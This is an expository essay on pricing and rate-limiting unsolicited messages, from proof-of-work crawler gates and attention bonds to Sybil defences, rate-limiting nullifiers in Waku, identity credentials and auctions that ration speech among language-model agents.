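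Iaso's launch post for Anubis says that the gate lets through a crawler that solves the puzzle, because the crawler is then "functionally a browser". By that standard, Anubis succeeds if it blocks the simplest programs, even if other crawlers solve the puzzle. The page that visitors see while they wait calls the puzzle a placeholder, meant to give the developers time to find better ways of recognizing automated browsers. The project's README now refers to "one or more challenges" instead of a proof of work, calls Anubis "a bit of a nuclear response" and says that most websites should not need it.

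In early August 2026, Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, reported that bots were solving difficulty 5. He thought difficulty 6 would leave the site usable only for "extremely patient people". Iaso agreed that difficulty 6 took far too long even on reasonable hardware, and offered him something else to try. One user replied that a laptop had once taken more than three minutes to get into the archive.

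By the end of that month, the archive was receiving about 6 million requests a day for individual changes. Anubis stopped 66% of them, and 33% came with a correct solution. Ryabitsev estimates, using what he calls generous assumptions, that about 2% of the traffic is legitimate. Even if every legitimate request got through, crawlers would account for about 94% of the requests that passed Anubis. These figures are rough because the bots look like real browsers. In another post from the same month, Ryabitsev-Prime put the share he could filter out at about 45%, with some help from other rules.

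The gate still reduces the load, but crawlers occupy 14 to 16 of the archive's 90 processor cores at any given time, more than all legitimate visitors use together. Ryabitsev is now removing features that generate large numbers of pages and restricting those that need a lot of computing power, so he expects anonymous visitors to lose some functions.

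## Should the sender burn the cost, pay it or deposit it?

The computation that a crawler does to pass Anubis is a burnt cost, because the website receives nothing from it. The crawler's operator could instead make a transferred payment, which the website would receive and could spend on more processors. Or the operator could leave a deposit and get it back unless the visit was unwelcome. All three charges can deter the same traffic, but they leave the operator and the website with very different amounts of money.

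### The attention bond

*An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) presents such a deposit for email, called an attention bond. It builds on Scott Fahlman's proposal that strangers should make a binding offer to pay for interrupting someone. Templeton describes a similar "e-stamp", which represents only a potential payment from sender to recipient.

If a selling agent wanted to write to a buying agent for the first time, the bond would work as follows:

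1. The buying agent sets the size of the deposit, say $1. It can raise or lower the amount as its attention becomes more or less scarce.
2. The selling agent sends an offer. The buying agent's mail server finds no deposit and refuses to deliver it.
3. The selling agent, or its mail server, places $1 with an escrow agency, a third party that holds the money until the buying agent decides.
4. The agency confirms the deposit, and the server delivers the offer.
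5. The buying agent reads the offer and may claim the dollar for any reason. If it does nothing, the agency returns the dollar to the seller after a set time.
6. If the buying agent wants to hear from this seller again, it adds the seller to a list of trusted senders, who need no deposit.

The list is useful only if other senders can't forge the seller's identity. With a reliable list, the bond affects only first contacts, whereas a tax on every message also burdens conversations that both sides want.

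If the deposit is φ and the reader keeps it with probability p, the sender expects to pay p × φ. Because the reader decides after reading, p can be high for unwelcome senders and low for welcome ones, even though everyone posts the same deposit. Postage lacks this feature. In *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008) make the related objection that postage amounts to a tax and makes no use of email's interactivity.

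The difference can solve the problem that defeated the flat fee in the earlier example, where good senders expected to earn 5 per message and deceivers 10. Suppose buyers see through 95% of the deceivers' messages and keep those deposits, but keep only 10% of the deposits from good senders. Deceivers give up when

0.95 × φ > 10, or φ > 10.5,

and good senders continue as long as

0.1 × φ < 5, or φ < 50.

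Any deposit between 10.5 and 50 therefore removes the deceivers and keeps the good senders. But this depends on when buyers choose to keep the deposit. If they kept it whenever they turned down an offer, good senders, whose offers fail half the time, would leave at a deposit of 10, just before the deceivers did. Buyers must also recognize a deception before the agency returns the money.

### Who gains from the charge

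Loder and colleagues' formal model covers a single message from a stranger. The sender knows the message's value to itself but not its value to the reader, who learns that only by reading. In the basic version, the two values are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere within its range.

Suppose the sender's gain lies between 0 and 10 cents, sending is free, and the average message costs its reader a net 4 cents. If the sender expects to pay x cents, it writes only when its gain exceeds x, so a share (10 − x)/10 of potential messages gets sent. If the reader receives the charge, its average gain per potential message is

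(10 − x)/10 × (x − 4).

This is zero at x = 4, where the charge just covers the nuisance, and again at x = 10, where nobody writes. The reader does best halfway between, at x = 7.

A payment from the sender to the reader cancels out when their gains are added together. A message is worth sending if the sender gains more than the 4 cents the reader loses, so a 4-cent charge makes senders write exactly those messages. The table gives average gains in cents per potential message, first with the charge paid to the reader and then with the same charge burnt.

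| Expected charge | Messages sent | Sender's gain | Reader's gain, charge paid | Total, charge paid | Reader's gain, charge burnt | Total, charge burnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 | −2.40 | −0.60 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 | −1.20 | −0.75 |

A reader that sets its own price charges 7 cents, which deters messages that would have earned their senders between 4 and 7 cents. Those messages would have been worth sending, but the reader earns more by charging the remaining senders a higher price.

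In general, the total is highest when the expected charge equals the cost of reading minus the average value to the reader. Lemma 2 of the 2004 paper prints this with the opposite sign, which in the example would make readers pay senders 4 cents for every nuisance message. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) gives the correct sign.

A negative charge, where the reader pays the sender, makes sense when readers want messages that senders would otherwise have no reason to send. If a custom quotation costs a seller 2 cents to prepare, earns it nothing on average and is worth 5 cents to the buying agent, the buying agent could post a deposit of 3 cents for the seller to keep. The seller would gain 1 cent and the buying agent 2 cents.

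In this example, burning the charge turns a small gain into a loss. Any burnt charge between 2 and 10 cents leaves the sender and reader together worse off than if nobody could write at all. The reader's losses still fall, from 4 cents to 1.2 cents at the highest charge in the table, so a reader that counts only its own losses would demand the computation anyway.

### Beating a perfect filter

Loder and colleagues compare the bond with an imaginary free, error-free filter that deletes every message worth less to the reader than the cost of reading it. They find that the bond can do better for some distributions of value. The filter deletes a message that would cost its reader 1 cent even if it would earn its sender 9 cents. With a bond, the sender can compensate the reader, and both can gain.

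The result depends on how widely the messages vary in value to the reader. In the next table, the average value stays at −4 cents and only the range changes, with every value in the range equally likely. The reader who uses the bond charges 7 cents.

| Reader's net value per message | Share that passes the filter | Reader's gain, filter | Reader's gain, bond | Total, filter | Total, bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
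| −10 to 2 | 17% | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| −14 to 6 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 1.35 |
| −20 to 12 | 38% | 2.25 | 0.90 | 4.13 | 1.35 |

The filter picks out the messages that this reader likes. The bond cannot do so here, because senders don't know the reader's tastes and a high price deters good and bad messages alike. It wins in the first row because there is little worth picking out and senders have a lot to pay with. Loder and colleagues accept that a bond can do harm where most messages are welcome. (Proposition 1 of the 2006 paper would favour the bond in every row, because the short test it prints also has a sign reversed. The inequality in its proof agrees with the table.)

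Senders do better when they can learn about readers from the size of the deposit each reader asks for. The 2006 paper considers two kinds of sender and readers who like one kind, the other or both. For example, if some buying agents want chairs and others want software, sellers who can't tell them apart write to all of them. A flat tax can reduce these wasted messages only by driving out the less profitable trade entirely, which leaves its customers with nothing. If chair buyers and software buyers ask for different deposits, sellers can infer who wants what. A chair seller then avoids software buyers because it would lose its deposit.

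### When burning is worth its waste

*Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) studies systems that can make participants waste time or computation but cannot collect money from them. The designer wants to maximize the participants' total value minus what they burn.

Suppose only one of two agents can access a network. Access is worth 9 to one and 6 to the other, and only they know this. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and burns the amount of the lower bid, so the net value is 3. A lottery burns nothing and has an average value of 7.5. If the lower value is 2 instead of 6, the auction's net value is 7 and the lottery's average value is 5.5. The lottery is better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower one.

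With many participants, the answer depends on the hazard rate, which measures what share of the people who value access at v or more are bunched just above v. If values are spread evenly up to a limit, the hazard rate rises with v, because everyone left near the top is close to the limit. A burnt price high enough to exclude most people then uses up nearly everything the rest would have gained. If the hazard rate falls as v rises, the people willing to pay a high price typically value access at much more than that price, so they keep a large gain.

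Hartline and Roughgarden prove that if participants' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a free lottery is best when the distribution's hazard rate rises throughout, and an auction is best when it falls throughout. In mixed cases, the best scheme may use bids to separate some values and a lottery to choose among others.

The effect is large in the market where 1,000 sellers compete for a buying agent that reads 100 offers. In the first row of the table below, the sellers' gains are spread evenly between $0 and $1. In the second row, the average gain is still 50 cents, but one seller in four gains more than 50 cents and one in 100 gains more than $4.50. Each price is just high enough that about 100 sellers will pay it. The table leaves out the cost of reading offers.

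| Sellers' gains | Free lottery | Burnt price | Same price, paid to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | $50 | $5 | $95 |
| A few very large | $50 | $158 | $266 |

Proof of work could help allocate attention in a market with a few very valuable messages, though a transferred payment would do better. In a market of similar sellers, choosing one at random would waste less than proof of work.

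Hartline and Roughgarden also cover a provider that bears a cost for each participant it serves, like the reader who loses 4 cents per message. When senders' gains are spread evenly and average 5 cents, the best policy without transfers is to admit everyone and burn nothing, or to admit nobody if the reader's cost is above 5 cents. A burnt charge that admits only some senders is never best in this case. With the long-tailed distribution from the table, scaled down to an average of 5 cents, a burnt charge of 3 cents raises the total from 1.0 to about 1.6 cents per potential message. Paying the reader 4 cents instead would raise it to 2.8 cents.

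They also show that the value a system can lose by burning payments instead of transferring them grows with the logarithm of the number of participants per place. For a single place and 1,024 participants, their proof guarantees at least 1/22 of the value that transfers could achieve, compared with 1/1,024 for a lottery. They call this loss "relatively modest", which is fair compared with the lottery's worst case, but a system designer might not want to risk losing 21/22 of the value.

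A network could run such an auction without a round of bidding. Each sender would choose how much computation to do and attach proof of it to the message, and the network would forward the messages with the most computation and drop the others. On average this achieves the same net value as the second-price auction, even though the losers burn computation too.

However, the analysis assumes that the designer knows how much a burnt payment costs each participant. Hartline and Roughgarden say there are few positive results when that cost is private. It is private in proof of work, so the sender that attaches the most work may simply have the best hardware.

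### Readers who keep every deposit

A deposit also tempts the reader to keep it even when the message is good. After reading an excellent offer, the buying agent can keep the seller's dollar and still add the seller to its trusted list. A seller that expects enough future orders will continue writing. If all readers did this, p would be 1 for every sender, and the deposit would work no better than a flat fee.

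Loder and colleagues suggest four reasons why a reader might return the money:

- Returning it shows the seller that the reader is interested and didn't just want the deposit.
- A reputation for returning deposits attracts sellers with thin margins, provided that others can see what the reader has done.
- If sellers can write to only a limited number of readers, they choose those who ask for less, so readers have to compete.
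- Two parties who often write to each other save themselves the trouble of exchanging deposits.

The second reason would require a platform to publish how often each reader keeps deposits. The third is weak for software sellers, which can write to almost everyone. Loder and colleagues also mention that social pressure may restrain people who know each other outside the system, but it would do little between two programs with no prior contact.

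A reader that keeps deposits selectively may still punish the wrong senders. Suppose unwelcome senders gain up to 10 cents per message, as before, so the reader earns most by charging them 7 cents on average. Another group gains up to 20 cents per message, and its messages are worth a net 2 cents to the reader. The reader's best charge for this group is halfway between −2 and 20, which is 9 cents. The welcome senders pay more because they stand to gain more. Loder and colleagues show that a reader maximizing its own income charges the unwelcome group more only if the gap in value to the reader exceeds the gap between the two groups' highest gains. Here the gap in value is 6 cents and the gap in highest gains is 10.

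Readers can also lie about what they want. If chair buyers ask for a particular deposit, a reader with no interest in chairs can ask for the same amount and collect from every chair seller that writes. Loder and colleagues note that some people might join the system just to collect deposits this way. Someone might, for example, set up a buying agent that never buys anything.

One remedy is to give the deposits that readers claim to a charity or to other participants. Readers then can't profit from claiming deposits unfairly, and Loder and colleagues think this could produce the best possible outcome in some cases. In the worked example, the total at an expected charge of 4 cents would remain 1.8 no matter who received the money. But the reader would again lose 2.4 cents per potential message and would have little reason to bother claiming a deposit.

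### Escrow costs and refunds

The worked example treats deposits as free to handle. Loder and colleagues do the same in their main analysis, and add that handling costs would shrink the range of cases in which the bond beats a perfect filter. Suppose the escrow agency uses up e cents for every message, whether or not the sender gets its deposit back. The best possible total is then

(6 − e)²/20.

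The total falls from 1.8 cents to 1.0, the same as with no charge, when e is about 1.5 cents. If readers set the charge that suits them best, an e of about 0.8 cents is enough to cancel the benefit. For comparison, a postcard advertisement cost 31 to 37 cents to print and mail when Loder and colleagues wrote. They thought handling a bond would have to cost a fraction of what direct mail did, and that systems this cheap were not yet widely available.

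The refund rule affects how large the deposit must be. The agency returns the money when the reader does nothing, so a reader that often forgets to claim lets spam through for free. To impose an expected charge of 4 cents, the reader needs a deposit of 8 cents if it claims half the time and 40 cents if it claims a tenth of the time. Larger deposits are riskier for senders, and Loder and colleagues expect cautious senders to hold back some messages that readers would have valued, especially when the sender has little to gain.

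A sender also can't use a refundable deposit while the agency holds it. A seller that writes to 10,000 buying agents at $1 each can't use that $10,000 until the agents decide, even if it gets nearly all of it back.

Every sender must also open an account with an escrow agency and link it to a bank or another source of money. Rival agencies might adopt incompatible standards. In the worst case, a virus could move money out of an infected computer's account without the owner's knowledge. That would harm the owner more than having spammers steal processor time to solve puzzles.

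Loder and colleagues would not require deposits at every address. A company's sales department or an anonymous tip line may value incoming messages so much that any obstacle to senders would harm it more than spam does.

### Postage in the laboratory

Most of this analysis assumes that senders and readers respond to prices as the models predict. In *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005) tested the simplest pricing scheme, postage on every message, in two laboratory experiments.

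Yale Daily News described the experiment shortly before the researchers presented their findings. Groups of participants, including Yale undergraduates, worked on an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and speed. They could email each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate for email, and others paid a small amount per message.

Participants who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people and read a larger share of what they received. They also earned less in the game, and Sunder said the price of each email might have been why. The participants were exchanging help with a puzzle, so the experiment is better evidence of how a charge can affect useful messages than of how it would affect spammers.

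Kraut and colleagues also examined whether recipients would interpret postage as a sign of a message's importance. Recipients did not, even though postage made senders more selective. They could thus receive a better selection of messages without realizing it.

According to a Cato Institute commentary by one of the researchers, their proposed scheme for real email would pay the postage to the recipient and let senders choose how much to attach. Choosing the amount gives senders more ways to show how much a message matters to them than a fixed price does.

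A trial inside a large company suggests that readers may respond to such amounts. Employees attached different sums of a virtual currency to their emails, and the sum made a statistically significant difference to how quickly colleagues opened them, according to results quoted in Ascher (2008). This does not contradict the laboratory result, because someone may open a message sooner for the currency without thinking it more important.

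## What if one attacker controls many identities?

Quotas, reputations and lists of trusted senders all attach to an account, and one party can open many accounts. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), one party acts under many identities to escape limits or gain influence. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, point out that a user of an open system can create unlimited identities but has a limited number of machines and limited bandwidth.

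### What free identities undo

If a rate limit applies to each account, a firm with 1,000 accounts can send 1,000 times as many messages as a firm with one. People could always open extra accounts, but agents make those accounts less work to use, because the firm can copy one agent's instructions and run the copy under another name. The firm can then send as many messages as it wants by adding copies, even if each copy stays within its limit.

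Allowing free first messages fails in the same way, since each new account can send one and then disappear. A fraudulent seller can also escape a bad reputation by changing its name, or have its accounts praise one another's chairs. It can even pose as both of the sellers whose reports a buying agent compares.

A flat price per message is less vulnerable to this attack. Ten thousand messages at 5 cents cost $500 whether they come from one account or from 10,000. Splitting messages across accounts helps the attacker only when each new account gets something free or cheap. Liu and Camp's reputation-based puzzles avoid this by giving newcomers the hardest puzzles, so an attacker must do extra computation for each new identity.

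### A price for each identity

If an identity costs E and sends q messages before the platform closes it, the entry price adds E/q to the cost of each message. The chair seller expects to earn 4 cents per message and the fraudster expects 40 cents. If every account lasts for 300 messages, the honest seller will pay up to $12 for one and the fraudster up to $120, so no entry price excludes only the fraudster. But if the platform catches fraudsters after five messages, a fraudster will pay at most $2, and any entry price between $2 and $12 will deter the fraudster but not the honest seller.

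Resource burning replaces an entry fee with a requirement that each identity verifiably consume a resource. The resource is usually computation, but Gupta and colleagues also list storage space, human effort and radio channels. A device with one radio can listen to only one channel at a time, so a base station can test two identities by assigning them to different channels, sending a random message on one channel and asking for it back. If a single device is behind both identities, it fails at least half the time.

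The main fault of resource burning is that honest participants must burn resources even when nobody attacks. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that people spent 150,000 hours a day in 2012 solving CAPTCHAs, the small visual tests that websites use to exclude programs. The amount burned can be very large if the designer has to fix it in advance for the worst attack the system should survive. One older scheme, REMP, makes every member solve challenges at regular intervals. To withstand an attacker that burns 10 million units a second and holds an eighteenth of all resources, its honest members would have to burn 170 million units a second, even when there is no attack.

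### Charging more when more identities arrive

Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, propose a scheme called Ergo, whose entry price rises during an attack and falls afterwards. (Churn means members joining and leaving.) A server runs it as follows:

1. To join, an identity solves a challenge whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that joined just before it. The server counts back over the average time between two honest arrivals.
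2. When arrivals and departures since the last purge reach one eleventh of the membership, the server holds another. All members must solve a challenge of difficulty 1 at the same time, and the server removes those that fail.
3. The server updates its estimate of the honest arrival rate whenever enough of the membership has changed.

The purge limits how many fake identities can accumulate. If the attacker holds an eighteenth of the resources, it can solve at most an eighteenth of the challenges in time. If 1,980 members remain after a purge, at most 110 of them are fake. The next purge comes after 180 arrivals, so even if all of those are fake, the attacker has at most 290 of the 2,160 identities, or about 13%.

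The third step is difficult because the server cannot tell honest arrivals from fake ones. The server compares the membership at two moments, so fake identities that join and leave in between do not affect the comparison. It waits until the identities that differ amount to five eighths of the current membership. Fakes never make up more than a sixth of the members, so honest members must account for part of that change. The server then divides the current membership by the time that has passed.

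Let T be the attacker's spending per second and J the number of honest identities that join per second. The theorem states that if the attacker holds at most 1/18 of the resources, fake identities always make up less than 1/6 of the membership, and honest members together spend at most a constant times

α⁶β⁴ × (√(T(J + 1)) + J)

per second. The factor α measures how much the honest arrival rate can change from one period to the next, where a period lasts until the honest membership has changed by three quarters. The factor β measures how unevenly honest members arrive and leave within a period. Both equal 1 if arrivals are perfectly steady. If both equal 2, they multiply the bound by 1,024. (The lemma from which the theorem is supposed to follow has different powers, up to α¹¹β¹⁴, so the exact dependence on α and β is doubtful.)

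The proof also assumes that nobody can steal solutions or compute them in advance, that honest members' clocks agree, and that the honest members who leave are a random selection. The guarantee can fail, but the probability of failure becomes very small in large systems.

### An attacker with 10,000 units a second

Suppose one honest identity arrives per second, and the attacker has a budget of 10,000 units of work per second, where one unit is the work needed to solve the easiest challenge. If the attacker adds 100 identities per second, each must do about 100 units of work, which uses up the budget. The honest newcomer must also do about 100 units. To double the newcomer's work, the attacker has to add twice as many identities and do twice as much work for each, which takes four times the budget. The honest newcomer's work therefore grows with the square root of the attacker's total work.

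Without constants, the formula gives √(10,000 × 2) + 1, or about 142 units a second for all honest members combined. The constants matter because each purge requires one unit from every member. Ignoring departures, a purge happens each time arrivals reach one eleventh of the membership, so each arrival requires about 11 units from the existing members combined. The table adds this amount.

| Attacker's spending per second | Fake arrivals per second | Honest spending, formula without constants | Honest spending, with purges at full cost |
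|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 142 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,415 | 12,000 |

In a small attack, honest members can spend more than the attacker. But they spend only about an eighth as much when the attacker spends 10,000 units, and about an eightieth as much when the attacker spends a million. If the entry price stayed at one unit, an attacker with 10,000 units could add 10,000 identities a second, and honest members would spend about 110,000 units on the resulting purges. The rising price protects existing members mainly by slowing the arrivals that trigger purges.

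No scheme of this kind can do much better. In *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019), Gupta, Saia and Young prove that in any scheme where members must spend resources to join and again after a fixed share of the membership has changed, an attacker can force honest members to spend roughly √(TJ) + J.

Gupta and colleagues tested Ergo in simulations, using data on when members joined and left four networks, including Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In the largest attacks, honest members used up to about 100 times fewer resources than under earlier schemes. Adding a program that recognizes fake identities increased the reduction to as much as 1,000 times, but the researchers did not run such a program and instead assumed it was 98% accurate, a figure from another study.

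The assumption about the attacker's resources is hard to meet if the resource is computation. One RTX 5090 graphics card outperforms 10,000 of the free virtual machines from the earlier comparison combined, so its owner would hold far more than an eighteenth of the total.

### Raising the price of each request

A server can also apply the rising price to individual requests, regardless of who sends them. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam, Saia, Young and colleagues, 2022) studies denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a server more requests than it can handle. In the paper's basic algorithm, the first request costs 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. The price returns to 1 when the server estimates that it has received a genuine request since the last reset.

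If an attacker sends 100 requests before a genuine one arrives, it spends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units. The genuine client spends 101, and the server spends another 101 serving all the requests. Together they spend 202, or 4% of the attacker's total. With 1,000 bad requests, that share falls to 0.4%. A filter doesn't give defenders this growing advantage. Even if it stops 99.9% of bad requests, the server spends ten times as much serving the remaining 0.1% when the attack grows tenfold.

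Let B be the attacker's total spending and g the number of genuine requests. If the server's estimates are accurate to within a constant factor, the defenders' total cost is at most a constant times

√(B(g + 1)) + g + 1.

The server needs only rough statistics about genuine traffic and does not have to classify each request. But poor estimates weaken the guarantee. If they are off by a factor of four, the first term of the bound becomes 32 times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that some increase is unavoidable, but in this case they show only that it must be at least a doubling.

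Delays are also a problem because the price may rise before a client's payment arrives. In a second algorithm, the server changes the price only in powers of two, and a client doubles its payment if its request is rejected. This keeps the number of attempts small.

The model assumes that genuine clients will pay any price. If one unit is the 0.03 cents that a buying agent in the chair market spends to read an offer, an attacker can send 133 bad offers for $2.67 and raise the price enough to deter a seller who expects to earn 4 cents from an offer. If the server resets the price only when a genuine offer arrives, the price stays high until a seller with more to gain sends one. A competitor might willingly pay $2.67 to keep out every seller with a thin margin. A buying agent that collects the fees would profit from the attack, since reading the 133 offers costs it only 4 cents.

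### Deposits that expose repeat senders

With a refundable deposit, honest members don't have to burn anything. The platform must be able to detect when a member breaks the limit, which is difficult if members want to stay anonymous. Rate-limiting nullifiers are a cryptographic solution. Taheri-Boshrooyeh, Thorén and colleagues (2022), in *WAKU-RLN-RELAY*, adapted them for Waku, a messaging network without a central server, where volunteers' computers relay every message. In their design, each member may send one message per period, for example every 30 seconds:

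1. A member chooses a secret key and computes its hash. It registers the hash with a program on the Ethereum blockchain and pays a deposit into it.
2. In each period, the member's key determines a straight line. The line meets the vertical axis at the key, and its slope depends on the key and the period.
3. The hash of a message gives a horizontal position x. The member attaches the point on its line at x, together with a code called a nullifier, which stays the same throughout the period.
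4. The member also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It shows that the sender is on the list of members and computed the point and the nullifier correctly, but not which member it is.
5. Each relay checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its record of recent messages. If the nullifier is new, the relay passes the message on.
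6. If the same nullifier arrives with a different point, the relay draws the line through both points and finds the key. It sends the key to the program on the blockchain, which removes the member and rewards the relay from the deposit.

Suppose the key is 7 and the slope for this period is 3, so the line is y = 7 + 3x. A message with x = 2 reveals the point (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so nobody can work out the member's key. A second message with x = 5 reveals (5, 22). The slope must be (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the key must be 13 − 2 × 3 = 7. Real keys have dozens of digits, and the calculation keeps only remainders after division by a large prime.

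Points from different periods lie on different lines, so a member that keeps to the limit never exposes its key. Relays reject messages dated too far from the present, because a new member could otherwise send a message for every past period at once. A relay that discovers a key first registers a sealed version of it, so that others can't copy the key and claim the reward.

An attacker can still buy more memberships. The Waku team proposed a $5 deposit for 100 messages every ten minutes, which members could withdraw after 180 days, in a 2025 discussion on the project's forum, *The Cost of RLN Memberships*. Storm's pharmacy campaign sent 347.6 million messages in 26 days. Sending at that rate would have required a deposit of about $4,600. At 5% a year, tying up that sum for 180 days costs about $114. The campaign would have earned $560 if each of its 28 probable buyers had brought in $20.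 A refundable deposit limits how fast a sender with a given amount of capital can send messages, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of each message within that limit.

### How Waku performs

Revuelta, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2024), in *Message Latency in Waku Relay with Rate Limiting Nullifiers*, measured how much the proofs slow messages down. Creating a proof took 86 milliseconds on a MacBook and 767 on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Checking one took 3 milliseconds on the MacBook and 19 on the Raspberry Pi. They also sent messages from Singapore to Frankfurt through relays in Bangalore, San Francisco and New York.

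| Message size | Time to create the proof | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kilobytes | 0.24 seconds | 0.48 seconds |
| 25 kilobytes | 0.26 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| 500 kilobytes | 0.25 seconds | 2.47 seconds |

Revuelta and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 computers under low traffic, and every 25-kilobyte message arrived within a second. They left heavier loads and deliberate attacks to later work.

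Waku's *RLN Key Benchmarks* describes a separate simulation in which one of 100 computers sent 3,000 messages a minute when the limit was six. The others soon disconnected from it. The spammer kept its deposit because Waku had not implemented forfeiture. In the forum discussion, a member of the team acknowledged that such an attacker could try again later and would lose only the resources it had already used.

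As of mid-2025, Waku kept its memberships on a test network. *Virtual offsite recommendations*, a summary of the team's plans, describes deposit forfeiture as a longer-term task that would let a single honest relay catch a spammer for the whole network. So the measurements show that the proofs are fast enough for a messaging app, but not whether the threat of losing a deposit deters anyone.

*Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes Status Network, a working blockchain that replaces the deposit with reputation. Rate-limiting nullifiers enforce each user's quota of free transactions, and users can pay for more. Those who break the rules lose some of a reputation score that they cannot sell or transfer.

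### Proving who is behind an agent

Burnt costs and deposits limit an attacker only by its hardware and money. A platform could instead require a credential that is hard to buy in bulk. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct person, without necessarily showing which one. An owner credential identifies the person or company responsible for an agent.

| Requirement | What it limits | How an attacker gets round it |
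|---|---|---|
| Burnt entry cost | Identities per unit of the resource | Faster hardware |
| Refundable deposit with rate-limiting nullifiers | Messages per period for each dollar deposited | More capital |
| Personhood credential | Identities per person | Renting other people's credentials |
| Owner credential | Nothing by itself, but receivers can count all of an owner's agents together | Shell companies |

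With personhood credentials, an attacker gains nothing by copying an agent if all of a person's agents share one message allowance. But people can rent out their credentials. If each person may send ten messages a day, a fraudster who expects to make 40 cents per message could pay up to $4 a day to rent one credential. A legitimate company may also need to send far more messages than one person's allowance permits, so the platform would have to sell it extra messages.

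Owner credentials suit companies better, and they give a defrauded buyer someone to pursue for a penalty. But an owner can escape a bad record by setting up a new company, so a new identity costs as much as registering one. Nobody can collect a penalty from a company that has no assets.

The usual objection to both credentials concerns privacy. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and colleagues criticize centralized services such as WhatsApp for requiring a phone number or an email address and for letting the operator see who writes to whom. Cryptography can address part of this objection. Rate-limiting nullifiers build on a system called Semaphore, whose members can prove, without giving their names, that they belong to a list and have not already used their one vote. An issuer could check passports and compile such a list. Each platform would then see a code that stays the same for one person on that platform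 but differs on other platforms, so it could enforce one account per person without linking accounts across platforms.

The issuer would still know who had applied. A member whose key becomes public also loses anonymity. One participant in the Waku discussion sees this as useful because the network could then ban the spammer's passport or other credential, not just the account. But a member's key is exposed only if they send too many messages. A fraudster who sends one false offer per period never reveals a second point, so a person or institution would have to decide when to unmask them.

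The other objection is that credentials exclude people who lack a passport, a phone number or a long history online, or who have good reasons to hide who they are. *The Cost of RLN Memberships* compares deposits, which are open to anyone with the money, with free memberships for people who can show an established record, such as an old blockchain account. One participant recommends offering both. This lets more people in, but attackers will choose the cheapest route, and someone who qualifies by five routes may get five identities. That is tolerable for most purposes because five identities do much less damage than 10,000.

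App developers could also register on their users' behalf and pay the deposits, or run servers that attach their own proofs to users' messages. Under the second arrangement, users wouldn't need to register at all, but participants in the same discussion warn that it could lead to the situation they see in email, where a few large providers use spam protection to control who may enter.

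## What happens when AI agents must pay to speak?

An agent that learns from experience can respond to a price on messages by writing shorter ones, or by learning when it does better to stay silent. Researchers studied this long before language models, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a higher reward. In some studies, every message lowers the sender's reward.

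Charging agents to speak can stop communication before it starts. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (2006) analyses two learners that would both gain from communicating, even after paying for it, but have not agreed on what the signals "X" and "Y" mean. Suppose the speaker pays 1 to send a signal and a correct response is worth 5. At first the listener responds to both signals alike, so the speaker loses 1 each time and learns to stay silent. The listener then has nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that the agents seem to need a model of each other's minds. Language-model agents avoid this problem because they start with a shared language.

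In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents learned to bargain using both binding proposals and free messages. The free messages helped prosocial agents but not self-interested ones, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts when interests are far apart. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), cites a 2019 study with similar results. The survey also describes a method that rewards an agent when its messages change what others do. That would be a poor remedy for spam, since misleading messages can earn the reward too. Language models given selfish goals also gain little from free talk. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a single selfish agent cut cooperation in three one-shot games from nearly 100% to between 27% and 51%.

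### An auction for the right to speak

The most detailed attempt to charge language-model agents for speaking is the Dynamic Auction-based Language Agent, or DALA, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, designed for teams of agents that solve a problem together. In each round, the agents compete for a limited number of text tokens:

1. A small network scores the words of the question by importance and adds the scores to the agent's prompt. The agent's language model then writes a candidate message.
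2. Another network predicts how much the team will earn if the agent sends this message. Call the prediction v.
3. DALA subtracts the average v of all the candidate messages in the round, then divides the result by their standard deviation and by the message's length in text tokens. If the answer is positive, it becomes the agent's bid. Otherwise the bid is zero.
4. The bid also decides the form of the message. A bid in the top third of the positive range produces the full text, one in the middle third a summary, and one in the bottom third a few keywords. An agent that bids zero stays silent.
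5. An auctioneer chooses the messages with the highest total of bids that fit within the round's length budget.
6. Each winner pays for the harm it does to the other bidders. The payment is the highest total they could have reached without the winner, minus the total they reach with it.

The budget for each round is the number of text tokens left for the whole task divided by the number of rounds left, up to a fixed maximum. During training, an agent's reward rises with the team's progress and falls with the agent's own payments. The networks do not change after training.

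Suppose agents A, B and C have each written 100 text tokens, and the budget is 200. Their messages have predicted values of 8, 7 and 3. If each agent bid its value per text token, the bids would be 0.08, 0.07 and 0.03, so A and B would speak. If A were absent, B and C would both fit, and their bids would total 0.10. With A present, only B of those two speaks, for a total of 0.07. A therefore pays the difference of 0.03, which equals C's bid. B pays the same amount by the same calculation.

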